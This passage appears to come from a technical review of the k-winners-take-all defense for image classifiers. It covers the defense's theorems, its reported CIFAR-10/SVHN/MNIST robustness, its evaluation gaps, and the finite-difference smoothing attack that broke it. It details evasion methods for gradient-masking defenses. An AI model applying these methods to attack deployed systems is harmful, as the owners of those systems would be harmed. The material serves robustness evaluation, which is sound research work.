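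Xiao and colleagues don't put numbers into the condition, but it is easy to do so. (The arithmetic in the rest of this subsection is not theirs.) A CIFAR-10 image has $m = 3{,}072$ numbers. Take $l = 65{,}536$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ as before, and set the hidden constant to 1. Then $m/\gamma = 30{,}720$, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{30{,}720}{\beta} \cdot \ln \frac{30{,}720}{\beta} \le 65{,}536,$$

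which holds only for $\beta$ above about 4.2. The perpendicular change must then be at least $\sqrt{4.2} \approx 2.05$ times as long as the image itself, an angle of 64 degrees. For comparison, a perturbation of 8/255 per pixel value applied to a uniformly gray image can turn it by less than 4 degrees.

The formal version in the appendix, Theorem 9, is stricter. It allows $\beta$ only between 0 and 1, so 4.2 is out of range. Even at $\beta = 1$, the layer would need about 317,000 units, nearly five times as many as it has. The layer would be wide enough only if the constant were below 0.21, but the theorem requires a "sufficiently large" constant. For changes the size of the usual budget, $\beta$ is about 0.004 and the required width is over 120 million units. The theorem also adds a term $\log(1/\delta)$ to $m$, where $\delta$ controls the probability of failure, and this can only raise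 the requirement.

The proof does not show that the hidden constant is tiny. One of its steps bounds the probability that two given inputs share the same winners. For two inputs almost 60 degrees apart and a layer of this size, the bound is about 5.8, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

Xiao and colleagues were very probably right that small perturbations run into discontinuities, even though their theorem doesn't establish it for networks of the size they used. The theorem requires *every* sufficiently different input to have a different pattern, including inputs that someone has picked to try to keep the pattern the same. Ruling out all such inputs in 3,072 dimensions takes a very wide network. In a typical direction, though, the pattern changes easily. By the same estimate as in the table above, a random perturbation of about 0.03 on the 0 to 255 scale is enough to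 swap one pair of units in the first layer, and one that uses the full budget of 8 replaces about 290 of the 6,553 winners.

The theorem's other assumptions also limit it. Trained weights aren't independent random draws. Even before training, a convolutional layer differs greatly from the fully connected layer in the theorem, because each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image and units at different positions share weights. The theorem also covers only a single layer, while the interesting behavior of k-WTA comes from stacking many.

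### Theorem 2: why the network can still learn

Training uses gradients, as attacks do, so the discontinuities could disrupt it too. Changing the weights can change the winners and make the output jump. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless report no difficulty training these networks. They argue that the jumps are dense in the space of inputs but sparse in the space of weights, intuitively because a network has many more weights than inputs.

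Theorem 2 is the formal part of this explanation. Take $N$ data points $x_1, \dots, x_N$, no two of which point in the same direction. If the layer is wide enough, then with high probability

$$\mathcal{A}(Wx_i + b) \cap \mathcal{A}(Wx_j + b) = \varnothing \quad \text{for all } i \neq j.$$

No unit is a winner for two different data points, so training can adjust the weights for one point without disturbing the others. The appendix also concludes that, with disjoint patterns, some choice of output weights fits any given set of labels. The construction picks one of each data point's winning units and sets its output weight to the desired label divided by the unit's value. If the label is 2 and the unit has the value 4, the weight is 0.5. This proves that a wide k-WTA layer can memorize its training data, but not that it will classify new images correctly.

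As with Theorem 1, the weights are random and there is only one layer. A more serious restriction is that "wide enough" in the formal version means increasing the width $l$ while $k$ stays fixed, so the sparsity ratio $k/l$ shrinks towards zero. The networks Xiao and colleagues actually use fix the ratio, which makes disjoint patterns impossible for more than a handful of images. At a ratio of 0.1, at most ten images can have disjoint sets of winners, however wide the layer is, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Two unrelated patterns at $\gamma = 0.1$ would share about a tenth of their winners by chance, and similar images share more.

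Xiao and colleagues concede that patterns in practice are "not fully separated but weakly correlated", and add a second argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. The training loss is a sum over many images, and a small weight update changes the patterns of only a few of them, so the jumps are negligible in the total.

This second argument is more convincing. Theorem 2 compares the patterns of different images under the same weights, and doesn't directly show how the patterns change as the weights change. For a single image and a random layer, the jumps are about as dense in the weights as in the input. Changing every weight by a random 1% disturbs the layer's values exactly as much, on average, as changing the input by 1% of its length, so it causes the same number of swaps. Averaging, together with small steps, probably protects training from these jumps. The average loss over a batch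 of 256 images is much smoother than the loss for any one image.

### The argument that no smooth substitute exists

By 2019 anyone proposing a non-differentiable defense had to explain why BPDA, which swaps in a smooth function on the backward pass, would not break it. In the earlier version of their paper, Xiao and colleagues argued that a slight change to the winners in an early layer can cause "a radical reorganization of activation patterns in later layers", so the small errors of a smooth substitute would build up with every further layer. They considered it "extremely hard, if not impossible" to approximate a k-WTA network well with a smooth function, and concluded that their design prevented BPDA attacks. In the published version they repeated the point about later layers but claimed only that they were "not aware of any possible smooth approximation" that would make BPDA work.

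A rough calculation for random layers with $\gamma = 0.1$ (again not from the paper) supports the premise about later layers. If the input to a layer changes by a small fraction $r$ of its length, the number of swaps is proportional to $r$. Each swap adds a jump of roughly fixed size, and because the jumps point in unrelated directions, their combined size grows with the square root of their number. The layer's output therefore changes by a fraction of about $0.84\sqrt{r}$, which is much larger than $r$ when $r$ is small. A change of 0.1% in the image, about an eighth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, becomes 3% after one layer, 14% after two and more than 30% after three. In comparable ReLU layers it stays at around 0.1%. The numbers will differ in trained networks, but the square root comes from the jumps, not the details of the weights. Tramèr and colleagues likewise describe k-WTA as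 a "chaotic partitioning" of the activation patterns in which small changes to the input lead to large jumps in the predictions.

No continuous function can follow a jump closely. Near a drop from 4.95 to 1.05, any continuous approximation must be off by at least 1.95, half the height of the drop, on one side or the other.

But BPDA doesn't need a close approximation of the whole network. The attacker still runs the real network forwards, so approximation errors don't accumulate in that pass. Errors in the substitute's slopes can accumulate, because backpropagation multiplies the slopes together, and the argument would have been better if it had relied on this. Even so, the slopes only have to give the attacker a helpful direction, and it is unclear how accurate they must be for that. Thermometer encoding is a discouraging precedent for the defense, because its bits also jump, and the attack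 by Athalye and colleagues succeeded even though the ramp they substituted is wrong by almost the full height of the jump just above a threshold.

The precedent isn't conclusive, because thermometer encoding has jumps only at the input, while k-WTA has them in every layer. Xiao and colleagues arguably gave a good reason to expect BPDA to be difficult, but no reason to think it impossible. They weren't aware of a suitable substitute, but this is weak evidence because nobody had yet had much reason to look for one.

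### From jumps to security: the missing step

Suppose that everything above holds for trained networks of realistic size: tiny perturbations change the winners, the output jumps, and the gradient at a point poorly predicts the output nearby. Attacks that follow the gradient should then do badly, but adversarial examples could still be easy to find, and the paper gives no argument to rule this out. Both theorems concern activation patterns, not labels, and a changed pattern is compatible with any label.

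The jumps could help an attacker. In the example with three units, a swap moved the output from 4.95 to 1.05. If the classifier assigned one class to outputs above 3 and another to those below, a very small change to the input would trigger the swap, which would be enough to produce an adversarial example. An attacker who couldn't use the gradient might still find one by trying inputs at random.

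Jumps also don't rule out a trend. For example, as the attacker moves in some direction, the loss might fall with slope −1 along short pieces of length 0.01 and jump up by 0.02 at the end of each piece. The discontinuities are dense, and the gradient is −1 wherever it exists, so PGD would move in the opposite direction to raise the loss. Yet each piece together with its jump raises the loss by 0.01, so the loss rises by 0.1 over a distance of 0.1. Comparing the loss at two points that far apart reveals the trend.

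Xiao and colleagues used much the same effect to explain why k-WTA networks can be trained, since jumps that are severe for one image average out in a sum over many. An attacker can similarly sum the loss over many slightly altered copies of a single image. Whether the loss has a trend beneath its jumps that the attacker can use depends on what the network has learned, and only experiments can settle that.

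## The robustness figures of 2019 and the tests left out

Xiao and colleagues answered that question with many experiments. They replaced ReLU with k-WTA in standard networks, changed nothing else, and ran the same attacks on both versions. Most of the results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031, and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with a budget of 0.047.

They trained each network in four ways. The first was ordinary training, and the second was adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues had defined it, with eight PGD steps per image. The third was TRADES, by Zhang and colleagues, which adds a term to the training loss to balance clean accuracy against robustness. The fourth was free adversarial training, by Shafahi and colleagues, which takes about as long as ordinary training.

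The attacks came from Foolbox, a public software library. PGD started at a random point and took 40 steps of 0.003 each. It could therefore travel 0.12, about four times the budget on CIFAR-10 and enough to reach any point in the permitted region. MIM took 20 steps of the same size, DeepFool took 20 steps, and C&W ran for at most 20 iterations at each of five settings of its penalty weight. The fifth attack transferred examples that PGD had found on a VGG19 network. Xiao and colleagues chose this older architecture because earlier work had found that adversarial examples from VGG networks transfer best.

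### The results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the accuracy of the ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with $\gamma = 0.1$ for k-WTA. The last column repeats the lowest accuracy under any one attack.

| Training | Activation | Clean | PGD | MIM | C&W | DeepFool | Transfer | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.3% | 13.1% | 27.9% | 55.6% | 62.6% | 13.1% |
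| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 46.3% | 45.9% | 43.6% | 46.8% | 71.0% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9% | 51.4% | 50.7% | 64.4% | 70.4% | 73.4% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | ReLU | 79.7% | 49.8% | 49.9% | 52.3% | 57.6% | 70.6% | 49.8% |
| TRADES | k-WTA | 76.6% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 62.2% | 66.0% | 72.3% | 55.0% |
| Free adversarial | ReLU | 82.6% | 42.7% | 41.6% | 44.4% | 49.7% | 73.4% | 41.6% |
| Free adversarial | k-WTA | 78.4% | 51.7% | 49.1% | 66.3% | 72.4% | 72.3% | 49.1% |

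With ordinary training, k-WTA was a weak defense even by these figures. Its accuracy under attack was 13.1%, compared with zero for ReLU, but MIM still fooled the network on about 85% of the images it had classified correctly. The jumps did not prevent gradient-based attacks from finding adversarial examples for most images.

The reported figures for adversarial training were more impressive. Worst-case accuracy rose from 43.6% to 50.7%, while clean accuracy fell by 4.6 points. That is a large gain in robustness for a change that takes one line of code and almost no extra computing time. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the gains were smaller, but clean accuracy also fell less, and sometimes not at all. Under free adversarial training, k-WTA at this ratio had a reported 82.8% clean and 46.7% worst-case accuracy, both higher than ReLU's.

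### Other data, networks and sparsity ratios

On SVHN the gain was smaller than on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, but larger with the other three methods. Worst-case accuracy with $\gamma = 0.1$ rose from 0% to 10.2% with ordinary training, from 42.7% to 56.9% with adversarial training and from 47.4% to 58.3% with TRADES. With free adversarial training it rose from 39.9% to 57.7%. (The original table gives 40.8% as the ReLU worst case here, although MIM had reached 39.9%. There is a similar slip for the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with $\gamma = 0.2$, where the worst case should be 3.9% rather than 4.2%.)

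The largest gain was on the MNIST handwritten digits, with a three-layer convolutional network and a perturbation budget of 0.3. With ordinary training, the ReLU network kept 0% accuracy under attack and the k-WTA network kept 62.2%. With the other three training methods, ReLU networks already kept between 94.7% and 96.0%, and k-WTA added about one point. If the 62.2% were accurate, a network that had never trained on an adversarial example would resist changes of up to 30% of the brightness scale on most digits. A single attack, PGD with 20 steps, is weak evidence for such a startling claim.

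k-WTA also improved robustness in other architectures. With adversarial training and $\gamma = 0.1$, replacing ReLU with k-WTA raised worst-case accuracy from 46.3% to 52.4% for DenseNet-121 and from 43.1% to 50.4% for a Wide ResNet. With ordinary training, worst-case accuracy was 0% for the ReLU networks and 12.3% and 18.3% for the k-WTA networks.

To find the best sparsity ratio, Xiao and colleagues started at 0.2 and gradually lowered it, measuring accuracy against 20 steps of PGD. Clean accuracy hardly changed and robust accuracy rose until the ratio reached about 0.1, below which both fell sharply. ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and the Wide ResNet all followed this pattern. The paper gives the perturbation budget for this test as 0.31, presumably a misprint for 0.031.

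They also compared k-WTA with local winner-take-all (LWTA), an older activation function that divides a layer into small groups and keeps only the largest value in each. With groups of ten units, LWTA keeps as many values as k-WTA at $\gamma = 0.1$, and its output is also discontinuous.

| Training | Activation | Clean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | LWTA, ratio 0.1 | 82.8% | 3.7% |
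| Ordinary | k-WTA, ratio 0.1 | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | LWTA, ratio 0.1 | 71.4% | 46.6% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, ratio 0.1 | 78.9% | 50.7% |
| Adversarial | LWTA, ratio 0.2 | 78.7% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, ratio 0.2 | 81.4% | 47.4% |

These figures are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. k-WTA did better than LWTA in every pairing, and also on clean images. With adversarial training, LWTA with a ratio of 0.2 scored slightly below ReLU, at 43.1% against 43.6%, so an activation function with jumps does not always raise the measured accuracy. Competition across a whole layer seems to matter, perhaps because one change can then affect units anywhere in the layer.

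### Loss surfaces and random noise

To see why the attacks failed, Xiao and colleagues plotted the loss around a test image. They moved the image along the gradient and a random direction, and computed the loss at 2,500 points. The loss surface was smooth for a ReLU network but full of spikes for a k-WTA network with $\gamma = 0.1$. A larger $\gamma$ made the k-WTA surface smoother. Adversarial training narrowed the range of the loss values but did not remove the spikes. They also plotted the ten class scores as the perturbation from a PGD attack grew. The scores changed smoothly in the ReLU network until a wrong class overtook the right one, but changed erratically in the k-WTA network.

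Xiao and colleagues argue that the spikes explain the robustness because they make the gradient "hardly useful for adversarial searches". The spikes do make the gradient a poor guide, but gradient masking also produces a jagged surface. The plots do not distinguish robustness from masking, because a spiky surface can still have many points of high loss within the budget. Making the plots required a gradient only to set the first direction. Each of the 2,500 values came from running the network forwards on a changed image, and an attacker can do the same and keep the image with the highest loss. Score-based attacks do this more efficiently.

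The published version of the paper adds a test that deserves more attention than it got. Xiao and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 images, along with small shifts, rotations and color changes. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 changes more than half of the pixel values by more than the 0.031 that an attacker may use. It lowered the accuracy of the ordinarily trained ReLU network from 92.9% to 69.7%, but that of the k-WTA network only from 89.3% to 80.2%. With twice as much noise the two networks had 27.0% and 50.9%. Xiao and colleagues conjectured that the jumps have the same effect as adding noise to the training images, so that the network learns to cope with it. (With adversarial training the advantage disappeared. ReLU had 73.9% at the higher noise level and k-WTA 69.8%, though k-WTA also started from a lower clean accuracy.)

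"Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All" presented the network's accuracy under noise as an extra benefit. Noise of the size tested must change which units win in every layer, yet the network gave the right answer nearly as often as before. Most of the resulting jumps therefore don't change the label, which must depend on something steadier than any one activation pattern. This makes it more likely that the loss has a trend an attacker can follow despite the jumps.

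### The transfer tests

Xiao and colleagues ran transfer attacks to check whether black-box attacks did better than white-box ones, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. They used four kinds of ResNet-18, with ReLU or k-WTA and with ordinary or adversarial training, and attacked each kind with adversarial examples made on all four. When the source and target were the same kind, the examples came from a second copy trained from a different random start. The figures are the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

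| Target | From ReLU | From k-WTA | From ReLU, adversarial | From k-WTA, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4.8% | 75.5% | 59.4% | 84.7% |
| k-WTA | 61.2% | 71.2% | 67.8% | 86.4% |
| ReLU, adversarial | 62.7% | 80.9% | 61.6% | 78.6% |
| k-WTA, adversarial | 79.2% | 78.6% | 69.2% | 67.2% |

The k-WTA networks kept at least 61.2% accuracy under every transfer attack, while white-box MIM had reduced their accuracy to 13.1% and 50.7%. Because the white-box attacks were clearly stronger, Xiao and colleagues concluded that the warning sign was absent. They also noted that adversarial examples made for k-WTA networks rarely fool ReLU networks, and suggested that the two kinds of network have adversarial examples that are in a sense "disjoint".

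The poor transfer may have a less flattering explanation. If PGD succeeds on a k-WTA network mostly by chancing on one of its jumps, the resulting example depends on where that network's jumps are, and another network has its jumps elsewhere. An independently trained copy would then be a poor source of examples, because PGD could not attack it properly either. The table gives this some support. Xiao and colleagues called the attack from such a copy the strongest black-box attack, but for the ordinarily trained k-WTA network, examples from the copy left 71.2% accuracy, while examples from a plain ReLU network left only 61.2%.

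Tramèr and colleagues objected to relying on transfer attacks at all. Two networks with the same architecture can learn very different internal representations if they start from different random weights, and a perturbation then often has to be much larger to fool both. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, and therefore can't disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. (The 4.8% in the first row of the table is an exception, but that network was undefended.) The two main claims for k-WTA on CIFAR-10 were 13.1% and 50.7%, so the transfer tests had almost no chance of refuting either.

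### The tests that were missing

Tramèr and colleagues were most concerned that Xiao and colleagues had run no score-based or decision-based attacks. In their appendix, Xiao and colleagues mention the boundary attack, which is decision-based, and two others that work without gradients, but dismiss them as "not as effective as gradient-based white-box attacks" because they rely on evaluating the model repeatedly. In the main text, they argue that black-box attacks are generally much harder because the attacker lacks information about the network.

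This is a fair summary for an ordinary network, whose gradient is informative and easy to compute, but not for a network built to make the gradient uninformative. Tramèr and colleagues give a simple counterexample, an undefended network whose final scores are rounded very finely. Suppose one score rises with slope 2 as a pixel value increases, and the network rounds it to the nearest 0.001. The computed slope is now zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. But an attacker who moves the pixel value by 0.01 in each direction sees a difference of about 0.04 between the two scores. Rounding changes that difference by at most 0.001, so the estimated slope lies between 1.95 and 2.05. The rounding therefore stops the white-box attack completely but barely affects the score-based one. Decision-based attacks get even less information from the network, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that they can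 do as well as gradient attacks if they run until they converge.

Xiao and colleagues ran their gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, which Tramèr and colleagues suspected was too few for the attacks to converge. Mądry and colleagues had found that the number of steps matters even for a ReLU network. An attack on a jagged loss surface probably needs far more steps, because many of them go the wrong way.

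Xiao and colleagues also did not repeat their attacks from new starting points, which according to Tramèr and colleagues can often lower accuracy by 10% or more. Repetition helps most when success depends on luck. If PGD has a 30% chance of finding an adversarial example for an image, a single run will probably fail and the image will count as robust, but ten independent runs will find one 97% of the time.

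The worst-case column has the same problem. It gives the result of the single best attack, but a real attacker can try all of them on every image and needs only one to succeed. For the adversarially trained k-WTA network, the four white-box attacks left between 50.7% and 70.4% accuracy. If their successes had been independent, only about 24% of the images would have survived all four. They can't be independent, because some images are easier to attack than others, so the combined figure, which Xiao and colleagues didn't report, probably lies between 24% and 50.7%.

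Tramèr and colleagues also criticize the scoring of C&W and DeepFool, which are $L_2$ attacks, under an $L_\infty$ limit. Changing ten pixel values by 0.1 gives an $L_2$ distance of 0.32, while changing all 3,072 by 0.031 gives 1.72. An $L_2$ attack favors the first change, which exceeds the $L_\infty$ limit and so counts as a failure. Accuracy should therefore be much higher under these attacks than under PGD, but Tramèr and colleagues found that the two were often only a few points apart. For the adversarially trained ReLU network, accuracy was lower under C&W (43.6%) than under PGD (46.3%), which suggests that the PGD attack was weaker than it could have been.

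The headline comparison uses the ReLU network's worst case of 43.6%, which comes from C&W. If only the two proper $L_\infty$ attacks count, PGD and MIM, the ReLU worst case is 45.9%, and the gain from k-WTA shrinks from 7.1 points to 4.8.

On the ordinarily trained SVHN networks, DeepFool cut the ReLU network's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, but the k-WTA network's only from 92.6% to 88.7%. PGD cut the same k-WTA network's accuracy to 10.2%. DeepFool does badly when its linear approximation is wrong, while PGD keeps moving by a fixed amount and may cross a helpful discontinuity by chance. The difference between the two attacks is a sign that the gradient was misleading, and that the accuracy figures depended heavily on how much each attack relied on it.

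Tramèr and colleagues also noted that Xiao and colleagues did not plot accuracy against $\varepsilon$. Such a plot makes gradient masking easier to spot. Xiao and colleagues varied the sparsity ratio, the architecture and the training method, but reported accuracy at only one perturbation budget for each dataset.

### The paper at ICLR

ICLR still accepted Xiao and colleagues' paper as a poster for 2020. Tramèr and colleagues used acceptance at a major conference as one criterion for choosing which defenses to study, because it indicated that independent reviewers had found the work interesting and sound.

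Between October 2019 and publication, Xiao and colleagues added the tests with noise and other natural perturbations and softened their claim about BPDA. The main results and the attack settings stayed the same, and the published version still contains no score-based or decision-based attack. But Xiao and colleagues had released their defense, so others could run the missing tests. Tramèr and colleagues used that release for their own attack, which reduced the accuracy of the two CIFAR-10 networks to almost zero.

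## The attack of February 2020

Tramèr and colleagues began with the k-winners-take-all paper and its source code, looking for reasons why the original tests might have missed adversarial examples. They then tried the simplest attack that seemed likely to work and made it more complicated only when it failed. Their account presents these steps in order. Earlier papers had mostly shown only the finished attack, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this was partly why designers kept testing their defenses badly.

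The attackers chose k-WTA because it masks gradients deliberately. They wanted to test the view, prevalent since the attacks by Athalye and colleagues, that gradient masking does not remove adversarial examples.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. They set the sparsity ratio to 0.1, where the reported results were strongest, and used the standard budget of 8/255. Like Xiao and colleagues, they took their attacks from the Foolbox library.

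### PGD with 400 steps

The first experiment ran plain PGD for 400 steps instead of 40. If the original attack had only been too short, the longer one should have made steady progress, but the loss fluctuated strongly throughout and did not reliably improve on average. PGD found some adversarial examples, but seemingly by chance.

An attack can find an adversarial example by chance and then lose it. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) re-examined the tests of several broken defenses, including k-WTA. For 23 of the 100 test images, PGD passed through an adversarial example but ended on an image that the network classified correctly. The software returned only the last image, so these cases counted as robust. Measured accuracy was 67%, but would have been about 44% if the software had returned the adversarial examples. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch,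 demonstrates the problem on five images. PGD fools the k-WTA network on none of them when it returns the last image, and on two when it returns the best one.

The fluctuations also made Tramèr and colleagues suspect that k-WTA might make a network easier to fool. The fluctuations could create adversarial examples even among inputs that an ordinary network would classify correctly and confidently.

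### The loss near a clean image

Next they looked at the loss very close to unaltered images. They chose a random direction, moved every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, and plotted the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. The network is wrong when this difference is negative. The largest change to the input in the plot was 0.1%.

Even within this tiny range, the difference stayed roughly constant, then jumped to a new level, stayed there, and jumped again. At this scale, the spikes that Xiao and colleagues had plotted are plateaus separated by sudden drops and rises. Each plateau has its own gradient, which is valid only within that plateau.

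The scale of the plot explains why PGD had made so little progress. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of 0.1% is at most about 0.001. The original PGD attack took steps of 0.003, so each step covered about three times the range of the plot and probably crossed several plateaus. The gradient computed at the start of a step was no longer accurate long before the step ended. Shorter steps would not have helped much. An attack with steps small enough to stay within a plateau would have needed hundreds of them to use up the budget, and the loss would still have jumped at every edge by an amount that could not be predicted from the gradient.

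(They found a similar problem in another of the thirteen defenses, by Pang and colleagues, which replaces the usual training loss.)

The attacker therefore has to measure the loss over distances much longer than a plateau. Tramèr and colleagues hypothesized that a strong black-box attack would succeed if it queried the network directly and estimated the gradient from finite differences "over a larger space". Tools for this already existed, including a score-based attack called natural evolution strategies (NES). Carlini and colleagues had included NES in their 2019 guide to testing defenses and written that the most important reason to run such attacks is to check for gradient masking.

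### The final attack

At each step, the final attack draws 10,000 random perturbations. Every entry of a perturbation $\delta$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma = 8/255$. The attack adds each perturbation to the current image and also subtracts it, which gives $M = 20{,}000$ altered copies. The paper then prints this formula for what it calls the average local gradient, where $L(x)$ is the cross-entropy loss (the usual training loss for classifiers) at image $x$:

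$$g(x) = \frac{2}{\sigma M} \sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \left[\nabla_x L(x + \delta_j) + \nabla_x L(x - \delta_j)\right].$$

The attack moves the image in the direction of $g(x)$, and repeats the whole procedure for 100 steps.

About a third of the entries in each random perturbation exceed the budget. This is allowed because the attack uses the altered copies only to find a direction, and the budget applies to the final image. The noise typically has an $L_2$ length of 1.74, the same as the largest allowed perturbation, which changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255. The attack therefore measures how the loss changes over the distance an adversarial perturbation can cover, which is far larger than a plateau.

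The attack evaluates the network two million times per image, 50,000 times as many as in 40 steps of PGD. If a graphics card could process 10,000 images per second, the attack would take a little over three minutes per image and 23 days for the entire CIFAR-10 test set. Tramèr and colleagues don't state how many images they attacked, though an accuracy of 0.16% implies at least 600 or so. Such an attack is far too slow for adversarial training, but fast enough to test a defense once.

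The attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the network with ordinary training and to 0.16% for the one with adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues had reported 13.1% and 50.7%, though the attack paper quotes the second figure as 50.0%. The adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network scored far below the 43.6% reported for the same network with ReLU, because the attack used during its training had been too weak to find most adversarial examples.

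These results are more conclusive than the figures they replaced, because anyone can verify an adversarial example, however it was found, by checking the size of the change and running the network on the image. Tramèr and colleagues did not attack the SVHN or MNIST networks or the other architectures, so their paper gives no corrected figures for those. Since all of them rely on the same mechanism, there is little reason to expect that they would have withstood the attack.

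### Why averaging works

The attack replaces the jagged loss with its average over random noise,

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}[L(x+\delta)], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The smoothed loss $F$, which averages $L$ over noisy copies of $x$, has no jumps, even where $L$ does. Moving $x$ slightly moves every copy slightly, and only the few copies right beside a jump cross it, so the average changes gradually.

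To find the gradient of $F$, write the average as an integral, with $p$ as the bell-shaped density of the noise:

$$F(x) = \int L(z)\, p(z - x)\, dz.$$

The image $x$ now appears only inside $p$, which is smooth, so it is possible to differentiate $F$ without differentiating $L$. For a normal distribution, $\nabla_x\, p(z-x) = \frac{z-x}{\sigma^2}\, p(z-x)$, and therefore

$$\nabla F(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}[L(x+\delta)\,\delta] = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(L(x+\delta) - L(x-\delta))\,\delta\big].$$

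The second form follows because $\delta$ and $-\delta$ are equally likely. With $\delta = \sigma u$, it is the finite-difference estimate that score-based attacks use. Averaged over random directions, finite differences therefore give exactly the gradient of the smoothed loss, including the effect of the jumps. Pairing $\delta$ with $-\delta$ also removes a large source of noise. If the loss is 2.00 at the image and 2.03 and 1.97 at the two altered copies, subtracting one copy's loss from the other's cancels the 2.00 and leaves the useful difference of 0.06.

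Averaging the local gradients, as in the printed formula, estimates $\mathbb{E}[\nabla L(x+\delta)]$ instead. In one dimension it is easy to see what this leaves out. Suppose $L$ is smooth except at the points $a_1, a_2, \dots$, where it jumps by $\Delta_1, \Delta_2, \dots$ (positive for a jump up). Integrating by parts over each smooth piece gives the average slope plus a term for each end of the piece. Where two pieces meet, their end terms add up to the jump between them, weighted by the density of the noise:

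$$F'(x) = \mathbb{E}[L'(x+\delta)] + \sum_k \Delta_k\, p(a_k - x).$$

Backpropagation can supply only the average slope, because it computes slopes at single points and a random copy has no chance of landing exactly on a jump. The sum over the jumps therefore never enters the average, however many copies the attacker draws. (For an image with 3,072 values, the sum becomes an integral over the surfaces on which the winners change, and each jump contributes in the direction perpendicular to its surface.) In a ReLU network all the jumps are zero, so the two estimates agree and EOT can average gradients.

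### Staircases and broken lines

A loss that is flat except for a rise of 0.02 at every multiple of 0.01 has an average slope of 2 over longer distances. Its local slope is zero wherever it is defined, so the average of 20,000 local slopes is also zero, and PGD with averaged gradients would never move. The table shows finite differences around $x = 0.005$, where the loss is 1.00.

| Nudge | Loss after nudge down | Loss after nudge up | Estimated slope |
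|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.006 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 3.3 |
| 0.013 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.030 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 2.0 |

The smallest nudge stays on one stair and misses the slope. The next one barely reaches the neighboring stairs and overestimates it. A nudge of 0.030, close to the standard deviation in the attack, crosses three jumps on each side and gives the correct slope. The formula for $F'$ gives the same slope, because jumps of 0.02 spaced 0.01 apart contribute 0.02/0.01 = 2.

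Averaging gradients works better on a sloped line. Suppose the loss has slope 1 everywhere but alternately jumps up and down by 0.05, once every 0.01. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.031 covers several jumps in each direction, so their contributions cancel and $F'$ is 1. Averaging the local slopes also gives 1, as does averaging finite differences over many random nudges.

Ordinary PGD would also succeed on this line, because any single local slope has the right value. A network is harder to attack this way because its plateaus have different gradients. If the slopes of the pieces alternate between 9 and −7, a single gradient points the wrong way half the time, but the average is still 1. An attacker who averages can then use either method.

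Averaged gradients can also have the wrong sign if the loss falls within every piece but jumps between pieces make it rise overall. Drawing more samples then reduces the noise in the average without correcting its sign, whereas finite differences give the correct sign.

Averaged gradients can break a k-WTA network only if the slopes on the plateaus correlate with the larger trend in the loss. Finite differences don't need that correlation, but they do need a trend. If the jumps made the average loss the same everywhere, the smoothed loss $F$ would be flat and neither method would find a direction. Xiao and colleagues' noise tests had already made this unlikely, because their network still classified most images correctly under noise larger than the attack uses. Near images of another class, most noisy copies should get that class's label, so the smoothed loss has to rise somewhere in between.

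The smoothed loss is an average over noisy copies of the image, so a few copies can make it high even if the network still classifies the final image correctly. An attacker can test that image directly and, if the network gets it right, try nearby images within the budget. On a jagged loss surface, such small changes often alter the output.

The attack also gets around the argument that no smooth function can approximate a k-WTA network. An attacker can use finite differences to estimate the slope of the smoothed loss by running the complete network on noisy images, without substituting any layer. Tramèr and colleagues left it as an exercise for readers to determine whether a differentiable approximation of k-WTA would also work.

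### The number of samples

The attack paper doesn't explain why it uses 20,000 copies per step. A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, suggests that the number is reasonable for finite differences. Each pair of copies measures the slope in only one direction, but the gradient has $d = 3{,}072$ entries, so an estimate from a few pairs consists mostly of noise. With $n$ pairs, and a smoothed loss that is roughly straight over the width of the noise, the correlation between the estimated and the true gradient is about

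$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (1+s)\, d/n}},$$

where $s$ is the variance that the jumps add to the measured differences, relative to the variance that comes from the trend.

An $L_\infty$ attack uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. If those entries are roughly normally distributed, a step based on the estimated signs raises the smoothed loss $\rho$ times as much as a step based on the exact signs.

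| Copies per step | Without jumps ($s = 0$) | With jumps ($s = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 9% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 27% |
| 20,000 | 87% | 67% |
| 200,000 | 98% | 94% |

At 20,000 copies, each step achieves most of the possible gain, and ten times as many would add comparatively little. The value $s = 3$ is only an illustration, since nobody has published a measurement of $s$.

Smaller samples can also work, because even a poor estimate points slightly in the right direction and the errors partly cancel over many steps. *Indicators of Attack Failure* used 2,000 draws with the same standard deviation. Together with more steps and a fix for the lost adversarial examples, this cut accuracy from 67% to 9% on 100 images. The paper's checks indicated that more steps or more smoothing would lower the figure further for some images. With 300 draws, the attack in the SecML-Torch tutorial fooled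 the network on four of its five images. Other settings also differed from the original attack, so neither test isolates the effect of sample size.

### Finite differences or averaged gradients

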